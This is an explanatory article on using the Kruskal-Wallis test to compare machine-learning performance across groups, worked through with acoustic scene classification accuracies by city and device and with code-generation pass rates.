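# The Kruskal-Wallis test for comparing machine-learning performance across cities, devices and other groups

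## Why test whether a model performs equally well across groups?

The Kruskal-Wallis test is a statistical test of whether scores from three or more groups could all have come from the same distribution. William Kruskal and W. Allen Wallis published it in 1952. The test uses only the order of the scores. The analyst ranks all the scores together, from lowest to highest, and compares the groups' average ranks. In machine learning, researchers often use it to check whether a trained model does equally well on different parts of its test data, such as sound recordings from different cities or phones, or sentences in different dialects.

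An overall score doesn't show whether a model performs equally well across groups. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a test set with 90 items from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every item from A right and every item from B wrong still has an accuracy of 90%. A disaggregated evaluation reveals such failures by reporting performance for each group as well as overall. The paper lists real gaps found this way, including five commercial speech recognisers with much higher word error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers, and six object classifiers with lower accuracy on images from poorer countries and households.

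Barocas and colleagues write about groups of people, but the procedure works for any property of the test items. A stratum is a group of test items that share a property, such as all the clips from Paris or all the clips from one phone. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard approach as splitting the test data into strata and calculating the performance measure separately for each one.

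### Sound classifiers in six cities

Triantafyllopoulos, Milling and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness and Underspecification in Acoustic Scene Classification*, applied this approach to acoustic scene classification, the task of identifying the kind of place a recording comes from. One reason was fairness, because a security system that relies on such a classifier should work equally well for residents of every neighbourhood. The other was underspecification, where several models score about the same on ordinary tests but behave differently in use.

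Mesaros, Heittola and Virtanen (2018) describe the recordings in *A Multi-Device Dataset for Urban Acoustic Scene Classification*. They recorded ten classes of scene, including airports, parks, trams and metro stations, in Barcelona, Helsinki, London, Paris, Stockholm and Vienna. At each location they gathered five to six minutes of sound, which they cut into ten-second clips. Device A was a high-quality recorder with in-ear microphones, device B a Samsung Galaxy S7 and device C an iPhone SE. The development data contain 8,640 clips from device A and 720 from each phone. Of these, 2,518 clips from device A and 180 from each phone are for testing, and the rest are for training. All clips from a location are in the same set, so no network was trained on clips from a test location. There are 83 test locations, each belonging to a single scene class.

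Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained five neural-network architectures on these data: a plain feed-forward network (FFNN), a time-delay network of a type common in speaker identification (TDNN), and three convolutional networks with 6, 10 and 14 layers (CNN6, CNN10 and CNN14). They fixed the training settings in advance, trained each architecture with five random seeds and averaged the results. They did this twice, once with only the device A clips and once with clips from all three devices.

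These are small networks by today's standards. *PANNs* (2019), which introduced the three convolutional designs, lists 4.8 million parameters for CNN6, 5.2 million for CNN10 and 80.8 million for CNN14. *Can Large Audio Language Models Understand Audio Well?* (Yin and Choi, 2025) used acoustic scenes to test four audio models, each built around a language model with 7 billion parameters. The study's accuracies are therefore little guide to current systems, and its value lies in how it used the Kruskal-Wallis test. Accuracy still differs between strata, at least among networks small enough for embedded hardware. *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2025) reports a baseline accuracy of 62.8% on device A and 42.6% on a simulated device absent from the training data.

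The table gives the accuracies of three of the five architectures on the device A clips, in per cent.

| | TDNN | CNN6 | CNN10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test clips | 57.2 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| Barcelona | 61.7 | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| Helsinki | 61.3 | 70.2 | 67.3 |
| London | 61.7 | 71.6 | 74.2 |
| Paris | 53.8 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| Stockholm | 47.4 | 73.1 | 68.4 |
| Vienna | 57.9 | 69.9 | 74.0 |

### Three questions about one table

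A reader can check whether one model's performance varies across groups, here cities, by reading down that model's column. CNN6 ranges from 62.0% in Paris to 73.1% in Stockholm, a gap of about 11 points.

Reading along the rows shows whether one model is better than another. Overall, CNN6 leads CNN10 by one point and TDNN by more than eleven. The groups in this comparison are the models, and their scores are matched because every model classified the same clips.

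Models can also have different strong and weak strata. Stockholm is CNN6's best city and TDNN's worst. CNN10 trails CNN6 overall but beats it in London and Vienna. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the difference between strata varies from model to model. An interaction can also occur between two properties of the test items, such as city and device. In the version of the experiment with all three devices, TDNN did best in London and worst in Stockholm on device A, and the reverse on device B.

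Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, although people often confuse them. Suppose one model scores 60% in Paris and 70% in Vienna, and another scores 70% in Paris and 60% in Vienna. With equal numbers of clips from the two cities, the models have the same overall accuracy and each varies by ten points, but in opposite directions. If the second model instead scored 65% in Paris and 75% in Vienna, it would be better in both cities and vary by the same amount, with no interaction between model and city. The distinction matters to a developer choosing a model. CNN6 and CNN10 have nearly the same overall accuracy, yet switching from CNN6 to CNN10 would gain about four points in Vienna and lose nearly five in Stockholm.

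### Could chance explain the gaps?

Any of these gaps might be due to chance in which clips ended up in the test set. If Mesaros and colleagues had recorded on other days or in other streets, every number in the table would be a little different. Barocas and colleagues warn that a bare comparison of group scores doesn't account for this randomness and can mislead.

Scores based on fewer test items vary more by chance. If the clips were independent draws, an accuracy of p from n clips would have a standard error (its typical chance deviation) of √(p(1 − p)/n). Device A has about 420 test clips per city, so an accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. Device B has only about 30 per city, so the same accuracy would have a standard error of 9 points. Groups shrink quickly when evaluators combine several properties. In a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, Herlihy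 and colleagues counted 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and 6 Hispanic women over 80.

A significance test helps judge whether gaps as large as those observed would be surprising if only chance were at work. It starts with a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. For CNN6, the null hypothesis is that its scores have the same distribution in all six cities. The analyst then calculates a test statistic, a single number that grows as the data depart from what would be expected under the null hypothesis. In the Kruskal-Wallis test this number is H, which grows as the groups' average ranks move apart.

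The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that this probability holds only if every other assumption behind the calculation is also true. A tiny p-value may mean that the null hypothesis is false or that another assumption, such as the independence of the observations, has failed, and the analyst cannot tell which from the p-value alone.

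Researchers call a result significant when the p-value falls below a level chosen beforehand, most often 5%. A false positive, or Type I error, is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. The 5% level caps how often that happens over many uses of the test, provided that its assumptions hold. People often misread this level as the chance that a particular significant result is wrong, and the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including statisticians and methodology teachers, and found widespread misunderstanding in every group.

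A test can also miss a real difference, even one that would matter to users, if there are too few clips. Its power is the probability of a significant result when a difference of a stated size exists, and power rises with the amount of data. With enough clips, even a trivial gap between cities becomes significant, so significance is a poor guide to the size of a gap.

To detect an interaction, the analyst has to test the difference between the models' patterns directly, because comparing p-values from separate tests of each model cannot reveal it. Greenland and colleagues show why with imaginary trials of a treatment. In one example, the difference between the treatment groups is exactly 3 in both trials, but one trial is more precise, so the p-values are 0.13 and 0.003 and only one result is significant. In another example, both p-values are 0.003, but the differences are 3 and 12. Likewise,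 if the cities differ significantly for both CNN6 and TDNN, the two networks may still have quite different weak spots. If the cities differ significantly for only one network, the patterns may still be identical.

### One test in place of fifteen

Even comparing a single model across six cities involves 15 pairs of cities. An analyst could test each pair separately, such as Barcelona against Helsinki, but each test would carry a 5% risk of a false positive. If the tests were independent and the model performed identically everywhere, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. The real figure is lower because each city appears in five pairs and the tests overlap, but it is still several times 5%. The 83 test locations would form 3,403 pairs.

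The analyst could make each test stricter by dividing the 5% by 15, which gives a level of about 0.33% per pair. This keeps the overall risk at or below 5% but reduces the power of every comparison. An omnibus test instead checks whether any difference exists among the groups, with one 5% risk for the whole set of cities. However, a significant result doesn't show where the difference lies. Paris might differ from five similar cities, or all six might differ, and the analyst needs further comparisons to find out. Someone who cared from the outset about only one pair, such as Paris and London, could simply test that pair.

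The best-known omnibus test is the analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the groups' means. The Kruskal-Wallis test is its counterpart for ranks, and studies of language models still use it regularly. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) applied it to the pass rates of generated code on three datasets, *DEPART* (2026) to scores across five tiers of languages, and *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) to four dialects. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) used it to compare four models.

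### What the sound study concluded

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues concluded that all five architectures had large biases across cities, locations and devices, and that location mattered most. They could not use plain accuracy for locations because each location has only one scene class. Instead, they calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for each location and divided it by the network's overall F1 score. At some locations, the networks scored little more than half their overall F1. From the pattern of scores, they also concluded that the architectures differed in which groups they handled well or poorly despite identical training settings, and they took this as evidence of underspecification.

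For each architecture, they ran one Kruskal-Wallis test with the cities as the groups and another with the devices as the groups. Both tests were significant for every architecture, and they concluded that city and device generally have a large effect on performance. They do not report H for any of these tests or state what counted as one observation. It could have been a clip, marked right or wrong, or a training run, with one accuracy for each city.

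## How is the Kruskal-Wallis statistic calculated?

Kruskal and Wallis (1952) set out the calculation in *Use of Ranks in One-Criterion Variance Analysis*. The analyst pools the scores from all the groups, ranks them from 1 (the lowest) to N (the total number of scores), and averages the ranks within each group. If the groups don't differ, each should contain a mixture of low and high ranks, so its average should be close to (N + 1)/2, the average of all the ranks. The statistic H measures how far the group averages are from that value.

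Kruskal and Wallis worked before computers were common, and they counted easy arithmetic among the advantages of ranks. They suggested writing the scores on cards or plastic chips and sorting those. Their other reasons for using ranks still apply. Ranks don't require scores that follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and they suit data that exist only as an order. However, converting scores to ranks loses information about the exact size of each score.

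Suppose there are k groups, and group i has nᵢ scores with an average rank of R̄ᵢ. If no two scores are equal, the formula is

H = 12/(N(N + 1)) × Σ nᵢ(R̄ᵢ − (N + 1)/2)²

where Σ means a sum over the groups. Squaring the distances stops high and low averages from cancelling out, and multiplying by nᵢ gives larger groups more weight. The factor in front divides the sum by N(N + 1)/12, which is the variance of the ranks 1 to N. Many books and papers print a version that is quicker by hand and gives the same answer. It uses the sum of the ranks in each group, Rᵢ:

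H = 12/(N(N + 1)) × Σ Rᵢ²/nᵢ − 3(N + 1)

### Eighteen accuracies from one network

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues published an accuracy for every combination of city and device, using the networks they had trained on clips from all three devices. The table shows CNN6's 18 accuracies in per cent, with their ranks in brackets.

| | Device A | Device B | Device C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 61.9 (10) | 55.6 (5) | 57.8 (7) |
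| Helsinki | 70.2 (16) | 58.7 (8) | 44.5 (3) |
| London | 71.2 (17) | 67.7 (14) | 56.8 (6) |
| Paris | 63.1 (11) | 38.1 (1) | 39.4 (2) |
| Stockholm | 73.4 (18) | 65.3 (12) | 66.0 (13) |
| Vienna | 69.7 (15) | 61.3 (9) | 54.7 (4) |
| Rank sum | 87 | 49 | 35 |
| Average rank | 14.50 | 8.17 | 5.83 |

The rank sums add up to 171, which matches the total of the numbers from 1 to 18, 18 × 19/2. The average of all the ranks is 9.5. Device A's average rank is 5 above this, device B's is 1.33 below and device C's is 3.67 below. The squares of these distances are 25, 1.78 and 13.44, which total 40.22. Each device has six accuracies, so the weighted sum is 6 × 40.22 = 241.33. Dividing by 18 × 19/12 = 28.5 gives H = 8.47.

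H does not depend on how far apart neighbouring scores are. The two lowest accuracies differ by 1.3 points and the third and fourth lowest by more than 10, but each pair's ranks differ by one. If the accuracy in Paris on device B had been 10% instead of 38.1%, H would still be 8.47.

### From H to a p-value

To judge whether 8.47 is large, the analyst needs to know which values of H chance alone would produce. Kruskal and Wallis begin with two groups. Under the null hypothesis, the ranks in a group of n scores are a random draw from the numbers 1 to N. Their average has an expected value of (N + 1)/2 and a variance of (N + 1)(N − n)/(12n), and it is roughly normal unless the groups are small. Subtracting the expected value and dividing by the standard deviation gives an approximately standard normal variable, whose square is exactly H. The square of a standard normal variable follows the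 chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so H approximately does too.

The other group's average adds no information, because the two rank sums must total N(N + 1)/2. Likewise, with k groups, only k − 1 of the averages are free to vary, and H behaves like a sum of k − 1 independent squared standard normal variables, which has a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Kruskal (1952) proved that H approaches this distribution in large samples in a companion paper, *A Nonparametric test for the Several Sample Problem*. Under the null hypothesis, the average value of H is exactly k − 1, even in small samples.

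Three devices give two degrees of freedom. By chance alone, H would then average about 2 and exceed 5.99 about 5% of the time. For two degrees of freedom, the chi-squared p-value is e^(−H/2), so an H of 8.47 has a p-value of about 0.014.

This p-value illustrates the arithmetic but is not evidence about the devices, because the calculation treats the 18 accuracies as independent when the same six cities recur under each device. Stockholm ranks first or second among the cities on every device, and Paris ranks last or second to last. Kruskal and Wallis warn that H is "not appropriate" for matched data like these and recommend the Friedman test, which here would rank the three devices within each city.

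### Tied scores

Machine-learning scores are often equal. Two clips that a network classifies correctly have the same score, and so do two answers that a judge rates 4 out of 5. Each tied score receives the average of the ranks that the tied scores would have occupied, so two scores that share places 15 and 16 both get 15.5. This leaves the average of all the ranks unchanged but reduces their variance. The formula for untied scores then divides by too large a variance, and H comes out too small. To correct it, the analyst divides H by

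1 − Σ(t³ − t)/(N³ − N)

where t is the number of scores in a set of ties and Σ is now a sum over all such sets.

The correction for ties is often negligible. If Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had rounded their accuracies to whole percentages, the only tie in the table would be between Helsinki and Vienna on device A, both at 70%. The rank sums would not change, and the correction would raise H from 8.468 to 8.477. In Kruskal and Wallis's example, 47 of 56 pig birth weights are tied, in 13 sets. The correction raises H only from 18.464 to 18.566, and they remark that making it isn't worth the trouble.

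Their remark does not apply to right/wrong scores, which form only two large sets of ties. If overall accuracy is p, the divisor is close to 3p(1 − p). For a model that gets 95% of its items right, that is about 0.14, so the uncorrected H would be only about a seventh of the proper value. The standard functions in R and Python's SciPy apply the correction automatically, but someone who types the textbook formula into a spreadsheet could miss a large difference.

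### The largest possible H

*Differentially Private Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing* (2019) gives a form of the statistic that holds with or without ties:

H = (N − 1) × (between-group variation of the ranks)/(total variation of the ranks)

The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between each score's rank and (N + 1)/2. The between-group variation is the same sum after replacing each rank with its group's average rank. For the 18 accuracies, the between-group variation is 241.33 and the total is 484.5, so the between-group share is 49.8%. Multiplying this share by 17 gives 8.47 again.

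H is N − 1 times the share of the variation in ranks that lies between groups, so it cannot exceed N − 1. It reaches that limit when all the scores within each group are equal but the groups differ. The test set that Barocas and colleagues imagined, with 90 correct items from group A and 10 incorrect items from group B, has an H of exactly 99. Without ties, the maximum is lower because scores within a group have different ranks. This maximum is (N³ − Σnᵢ³)/(N(N + 1)), or 15.16 for three groups of six.

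Readers can use the limit to check a published result, since a given H requires at least H + 1 scores. Suppose a paper compares six cities with five training runs per city and reports an H of 60. Thirty scores cannot produce an H above 29, so either the paper contains an error or the analyst used a different unit of analysis, perhaps individual clips. Readers can learn much less from a small H, because a sample of almost any size can produce one. Without a published H, readers cannot use this check to tell whether Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested clips or runs.

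### Right/wrong scores

When every score is either right or wrong, the test reduces to a comparison of accuracies. If a network gets W of N clips wrong, all the wrong clips share the rank (W + 1)/2, and all the right ones share a rank that is N/2 higher. A city with an accuracy of pᵢ therefore has an average rank of (W + 1)/2 + pᵢN/2. This is a linear function of accuracy, so the average rank adds no information to it.

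The usual way to compare several accuracies is Pearson's chi-squared test. Its statistic is Σ nᵢ(pᵢ − p)²/(p(1 − p)), where p is the overall accuracy. The tie-corrected H is this statistic multiplied by (N − 1)/N, which makes almost no difference in a large test set. In the example from Barocas and colleagues, Pearson's statistic is 100 and H is 99.

If each of the six cities had 420 test clips, the city accuracies of CNN6 trained only on device A clips would give a Pearson's statistic of 17.84 and an H of 17.83. With five degrees of freedom, the p-value would be about 0.003, provided that the clips were independent.

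Rayner and Best explain the link in *Extensions to the Kruskal-Wallis Test and a Generalised Median Test with Extensions*. They multiply Pearson's statistic by (N − 1)/N and split it into components, the first of which is the tie-corrected H. Right/wrong scores have only this component. Scores with more categories have further components that reflect differences in spread and shape. In one example, three instructors graded students from A to E. The Kruskal-Wallis component gave no evidence that any instructor marked higher than the others, but the next component showed that they differed in how widely they spread their marks.

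### Small groups and exact p-values

The chi-squared distribution only approximates the distribution of H under the null hypothesis, and the approximation can be poor when the groups are very small. The analyst can instead calculate an exact p-value by listing every way of dividing the N ranks among the groups, calculating H for each, and finding the proportion with an H at least as large as the observed one. This works because all the divisions are equally likely under the null hypothesis.

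Six scores can be divided into three groups of two in 90 ways. H is largest, at 4.57, when the groups don't overlap, which happens in 6 of the 90. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 6/90, or 0.067, so the difference between three groups of two can never be significant at the 5% level, however large it is. The chi-squared approximation gives a p-value of 0.10 when H is 4.57.

Kruskal and Wallis illustrate the problem with invented data on three bottle-cap machines, observed for five, three and four days. H is 5.656, which is significant at the 5% level using the exact p-value (0.049) but not the chi-squared p-value (0.059). Their tables cover three groups of up to five scores each. Near the 5% and 1% levels, the chi-squared p-value is consistently too high, which protects against false positives but reduces power. Near the 10% level, it is sometimes slightly too low.

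The University of York's *Upper Critical Values for the Kruskal-Wallis Test* gives a common rule of thumb that allows the chi-squared approximation for three groups if each has more than five scores, and for four or more groups if each has more than four. Three devices with six accuracies each meet this condition. However, the table gives an exact p-value of 0.0099 for an H of 8.222 with groups of that size, so the exact p-value for 8.47 must be below 0.01, while the approximation gives 0.014. For five groups of five, which also satisfy the rule, Headrick's *An Algorithm For Generating Exact Critical Values For the Kruskal-Wallis One-Way ANOVA* (2003) reports that the chi-squared cut-off gives a false positive rate of about 3.6% instead of 5%. The error is modest when the rule is met, but a borderline result is still worth calculating exactly.

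### Permutation p-values

The number of possible divisions grows quickly with the number of scores. Eighteen accuracies can be divided into three groups of six in 17,153,136 ways. A computer can estimate the exact p-value without listing every division. It shuffles the scores among the groups at random, keeping the group sizes fixed, and recalculates H after each shuffle. The estimate is the proportion of shuffles with an H at least as large as the observed one. In a worked example from Washington University in St. Louis, with four groups and an H of 12.87, 18 of 10,000 shuffles reached that value. This gives a p-value of 0.0018, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0010 to 0.0026. The chi-squared approximation gives 0.0049.

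Many programs count the observed arrangement as one of the shuffles, which prevents a p-value of zero and would make this estimate 19/10,001. The R package coin can run the test with 10,000 shuffles (Umlauft, 2018, *How to analyze data in a factorial design?*). Another R function lists every division by default if there are no more than 10,000 and otherwise samples them at random (R Documentation, *Computes a critical value for the Kruskal-Wallis H distribution*).

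Shuffling also handles ties correctly, whereas printed tables of exact values assume there are none. But as Umlauft notes, it requires the scores to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that every reassignment of them to the groups is equally likely. Freely shuffling the 18 CNN6 accuracies would break up the sets of three that belong to the same city, so a permutation p-value would not fix the problem in that example.

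### Many groups with few scores each

The chi-squared approximation can be poor when the scores are spread over many groups, even if the total number of scores is large. With 83 locations and two independent scores each, for example, H averages 82 under the null hypothesis and can never exceed 165, but the chi-squared distribution has no upper limit and spreads too widely. Kruskal derived the variance of H, which is close to 1 − 1/n times the chi-squared variance for many groups of n untied scores each.

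With two scores per location, the variance of H is thus about half what the approximation assumes, and a nominal 5% test would produce false positives less than 1% of the time. With five scores per location, as there would be if each training run supplied one, the rate would be roughly 3%. With 30 per location, close to the average number of test clips in the sound study, the variance almost matches the approximation. For right/wrong scores, the number of errors also matters. The usual guideline for Pearson's test is at least five expected right answers and five expected wrong ones in each group, but 30 clips at 95% accuracy would have only 1.5 expected errors.

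An alternative is to run an ordinary analysis of variance on the ranks. Its statistic, F, is a direct conversion of H:

F = (H/(k − 1))/((N − 1 − H)/(N − k))

F rises whenever H rises, so the two put every possible data set in the same order and have the same exact and permutation p-values. Only their approximate p-values differ, because these come from different distributions. Boos and Brownie (1995), in *ANOVA and rank tests when the number of treatments is large*, proved that the rank statistics approach a normal distribution as the number of groups grows while the number of scores in each stays fixed. Their results support taking cut-offs from the F distribution when there are many groups. Wang and Akritas continued this work in *Rank tests for ANOVA with large number of factor levels*.

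With only a few small groups, the F version can give p-values that are too small instead of too large. For three groups of six and an H of 8.222, the exact p-value is 0.0099, while the F version gives 0.007 and the chi-squared distribution gives 0.016. If the scores are independent, a permutation test works in both situations, and a computer can run it in seconds even with 83 locations.

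## What does a significant result say about the groups?

The p-value in a Kruskal-Wallis test is calculated under the strong null hypothesis that every group has the same distribution of scores. Kruskal writes this as F₁ = F₂ = … = Fₖ, where Fᵢ is the distribution in group i. For six cities, this means that the scores have the same average, spread and shape in every city. A small p-value is evidence that the distributions differ in some way, if the test's other assumptions hold.

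However, the test reliably detects only some differences between distributions. With enough data, it detects a tendency for the scores in at least one group to be higher or lower than the scores as a whole.

### Pairwise and relative effects

The pairwise effect of group A over group B is the probability that a random score from A exceeds a random score from B, counting a tie as half. It is 1 if every score in A is above every score in B, and 0.5 if neither group tends to score higher. The relative effect of a group is the probability that a random score from it exceeds a random score from a mixture of all the groups, including that group, again counting a tie as half. Brunner, Konietschke and colleagues (2018) use these two quantities in *Ranks and Pseudo-Ranks* to explain how rank tests behave.

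To estimate a pairwise effect, the analyst compares every score in one group with every score in the other. CNN6 has six accuracies on each device, so any two devices form 36 pairs. Device A has the higher accuracy in 32 of its pairs with device B, which gives a pairwise effect of 0.889. The table shows the effect of the device in each row over the device in each column.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Relative effect |
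|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device A | 0.500 | 0.889 | 0.944 | 0.778 |
| Device B | 0.111 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.426 |
| Device C | 0.056 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.296 |

A device's relative effect is the average of the three pairwise effects in its row. Larger groups get more weight in this average, so relative effects depend partly on how many scores each group has. The relative effect also equals the average rank minus 0.5, divided by N. For device A, this is (14.5 − 0.5)/18 = 0.778.

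### Building H from the pairwise effects

H depends only on the group sizes, the pairwise effects and any ties. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses this fact to correct the test for errors made by language models that grade other models' answers. The correction compares the model's grades with human grades on a small sample. It can use pairwise effects because they mean the same thing in a sample of any size, whereas an answer's rank depends on which other answers are included.

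The derivation starts from a single score. Without ties, its rank is one more than the number of scores below it, and these can be counted group by group. Within a group of nᵢ scores, the ranks run from 1 to nᵢ and average (nᵢ + 1)/2. Every other group j then adds to a score's rank the number of its own scores that lie below. On average this is nⱼwᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is the pairwise effect of group i over group j. The average rank of group i is therefore

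R̄ᵢ = (nᵢ + 1)/2 + Σ nⱼwᵢⱼ

where Σ is a sum over the other groups. If every pairwise effect were 0.5, this would come to (N + 1)/2, the average of all the ranks. Subtracting that value leaves

R̄ᵢ − (N + 1)/2 = Σ nⱼ(wᵢⱼ − ½)

For device A, the right-hand side is 6 × 0.389 + 6 × 0.444 = 5, and for devices B and C it is −1.33 and −3.67. These are the distances that gave an H of 8.47 in the original calculation. Putting them into the formula for H gives

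H = 12/(N(N + 1)) × Σ nᵢ(Σ nⱼ(wᵢⱼ − ½))²

The inner sum also equals N(qᵢ − ½), where qᵢ is the relative effect of group i, so there is a shorter version:

H = 12N/(N + 1) × Σ nᵢ(qᵢ − ½)²

Tied scores count as half in the pairwise effects, and the analyst divides the result by the same correction as before.

The shorter version shows why the test gains power with more data. Suppose three groups of equal size have true relative effects of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48. These effects add about 0.3 to H with 100 scores in total, 3.2 with 1,000 and 32 with 10,000, while the 5% cut-off stays at 5.99.

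### Differences that more data will not reveal

Kruskal showed that, with enough data, the test is almost certain to reject the null hypothesis if at least one group has a relative effect other than 0.5. If every relative effect is 0.5, the test may not detect a difference between the distributions, however much data there is.

Vargha and Delaney (1998) wrote *The Kruskal-Wallis Test and Stochastic Homogeneity* for behavioural scientists, who they thought were often unclear about the test's hypotheses. They call groups stochastically homogeneous when no group tends to score higher or lower than the groups taken together, and they proved that this is equivalent to the groups having equal expected average ranks. As samples grow, the test becomes steadily better at detecting departures from stochastic homogeneity, but not other differences. Groups with identical distributions are always stochastically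 homogeneous, but groups with different distributions can be too.

Groups can differ in spread without the test detecting it. If a model's scores are symmetric around 0.70 in every city but vary twice as much in Paris, a Paris score is still equally likely to be above or below a score from elsewhere. All the pairwise effects are 0.5, and collecting more clips will not make H grow. But unequal spread can change the rate of false positives, so Vargha and Delaney recommend analysing the ranks with versions of ANOVA that allow for it.

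Another way is for the pairwise effects to run in a circle. Brunner and colleagues illustrate this with three unusual dice:

- Die 1 has the faces 9, 16, 17, 20, 21 and 22.
- Die 2 has the faces 13, 14, 15, 18, 19 and 26.
- Die 3 has the faces 10, 11, 12, 23, 24 and 25.

Die 1 beats die 2 with a probability of 7/12, die 2 beats die 3 with the same probability, and die 3 beats die 1. If an experimenter rolls each die equally often, its advantage over one opponent cancels its disadvantage against the other, and all three relative effects are 0.5. The test then rejects at a rate close to 5% however many rolls there are, although separate comparisons of each pair would eventually find all three differences. (With unequal numbers of rolls, the effects no longer cancel.)

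Circles like this are probably rare among cities or devices, but they show how much information H leaves out. Six cities have 15 pairwise effects but only five average ranks that can vary freely, so very different sets of pairwise effects can produce the same H.

### Means and medians

Researchers often read a significant H as evidence that the groups' means or medians differ. Kruskal and Wallis expected people to use the test to compare means and thought this would often work in practice. But they warned that one group can have a higher average rank than another and still have a lower mean.

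Suppose a model always scores 0.70 in two cities. In a third city, it scores 0.75 nine times in ten and 0.25 otherwise. The mean is 0.70 in all three, yet a score from the third city is higher than a score from either of the others 90% of the time. If each city has ten scores, and the third city has nine of 0.75 and one of 0.25, the average ranks are 23.5 for the third city and 11.5 for each of the others. H is 18.3 after the correction for ties, and the p-value is about 0.0001. An ordinary ANOVA of the same scores would give an F of zero because the means are equal.

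The test isn't a test of medians either, although the medians in this example do differ, at 0.70 and 0.75. Suppose 60% of the scores in each of three cities are 0.70, and the other 40% are 0.50 in two of the cities and 0.90 in the third. Every median is 0.70, but the third city's pairwise effect over each of the others is 0.82, so with enough scores the test would almost certainly give a significant result.

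A significant result justifies a conclusion about medians if the distributions have the same shape and spread and can differ only by a shift up or down. An upward shift of five points raises the mean, the median and every other percentile by five points, and also raises the group's average rank, so a difference in any of these implies a difference in all of them. Kruskal and Wallis assumed in their account of the test that the populations have approximately the same form. In one of their examples, a comparison of two methods of chemical analysis, the p-value was below 0.01, but one method's variance was 16 times the other's, so they noted that, strictly, the result did not show that the means differed.

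Scores between 0 and 1 often fail this condition. If a model averages 0.60 in one city, its scores there can spread widely in both directions, but if it averages 0.95 in another, no score can be more than 0.05 above the average. A simple check is to plot each group's scores. If the shapes differ, the analyst can still conclude that scores in some groups tend to be higher, but should examine the means or medians separately.

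Right/wrong scores avoid the problem because accuracy determines the whole distribution. If two cities have accuracies of pᵢ and pⱼ, the pairwise effect is ½ + (pᵢ − pⱼ)/2, which is 0.5 only if the accuracies, and therefore the distributions, are identical. Circles are also impossible, since accuracies can always be put in order. For CNN6 trained on the device A clips, the accuracies of 73.1% in Stockholm and 62.0% in Paris give a pairwise effect of 0.56. Comparing medians would not show this difference, because the model classifies more than half the clips correctly in both cities, so both medians are "right".

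### Stochastic dominance

A significant result does not prove that at least one group stochastically dominates another, although writers often describe it that way. Group A stochastically dominates group B if the share of scores above a threshold is at least as large in A as in B for every threshold, and larger for some.

In the example with equal means, H is large even though there is no dominance between the third city and the other two. In the third city, 90% of scores are above 0.72, while none of the scores in the other cities are. But all of the other cities' scores are above 0.50, compared with 90% of the third city's. Someone who needs the best typical score would prefer the model's performance in the third city, while someone who cannot tolerate a score of 0.25 would prefer its performance in either of the others.

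If one group dominates another, its relative effect is higher, so the test will detect the difference with enough data. When a significant result reflects unequal relative effects, we can conclude about pairs of groups only that at least one pairwise effect differs from 0.5. The better group isn't necessarily better at every level of performance.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

A non-significant result does not show that a model performs equally well everywhere. The distributions may differ but have equal average ranks, as with the dice. More often, the test has too little data to detect a difference.

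Suppose a network has an accuracy of 50% in three cities and 70% in the other three, with 30 clips from each city, about as many as the sound study had for device B. Even if the observed accuracies match these values exactly, H is 7.5 and the p-value is 0.19 with five degrees of freedom, so the 20-point gap is not significant. With 420 clips per city and the same accuracies, H would be about 105.

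To support a claim of equal performance, an evaluator has to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter and then rule out a gap of that size, which a confidence interval for the difference can do. A large p-value doesn't rule out such a gap.

### Pass rates on generated code

*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* reports both kinds of result. The researchers gave seven language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, outlines of Python classes (bundles of related functions and data) and asked them to write the code. The score for each class was the proportion of its automatic tests that the generated code passed.

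The classes came from three datasets. ClassEval contains 100 tasks that people wrote for a benchmark. The "pre-cutoff" set has 200 classes from an older collection of public code, which were probably in the models' training data. The "post-cutoff" set has 200 classes from projects created after March 2025, which should not have been in the training data.

The researchers ran one Kruskal-Wallis test per model, with the datasets as the groups. They report the results as p-values, all below 10⁻¹⁴, which corresponds to an H above about 64 with two degrees of freedom. If all 500 classes were in the test, at least 13% of the variation in ranks is between the datasets.

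The researchers then ran Mann-Whitney tests, the two-group version of the Kruskal-Wallis test. For every model, ClassEval differed significantly from both sets of real code. Its mean pass rate was 44 to 61 percentage points higher, and the pairwise effects, converted from the effect size in the paper, were 0.73 to 0.82. They concluded that models do much worse on real classes than on synthetic ones.

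The pairwise effects also suggest that many pass rates were close to 0% or 100%. If pass rates clustered around the mean in each dataset, a gap of 50 points would leave hardly any overlap, and the effects would be close to 1. If every class instead passed all its tests or failed all of them, a gap of 44 to 61 points would give effects of 0.72 to 0.81, almost exactly the range observed.

With scores like these, the three distributions cannot be shifted copies of one another, so a significant H does not support reliable conclusions about medians. A median could jump from near 0% to near 100% if the share of successful classes rose from just under half to just over. The conclusion about means is safer because all-or-nothing scores behave like right/wrong scores, for which comparing ranks and comparing means give the same result. The researchers also estimated the differences in means directly.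 For GPT-5, the gap between ClassEval and the pre-cutoff code was 61 points (95% confidence interval 55 to 68).

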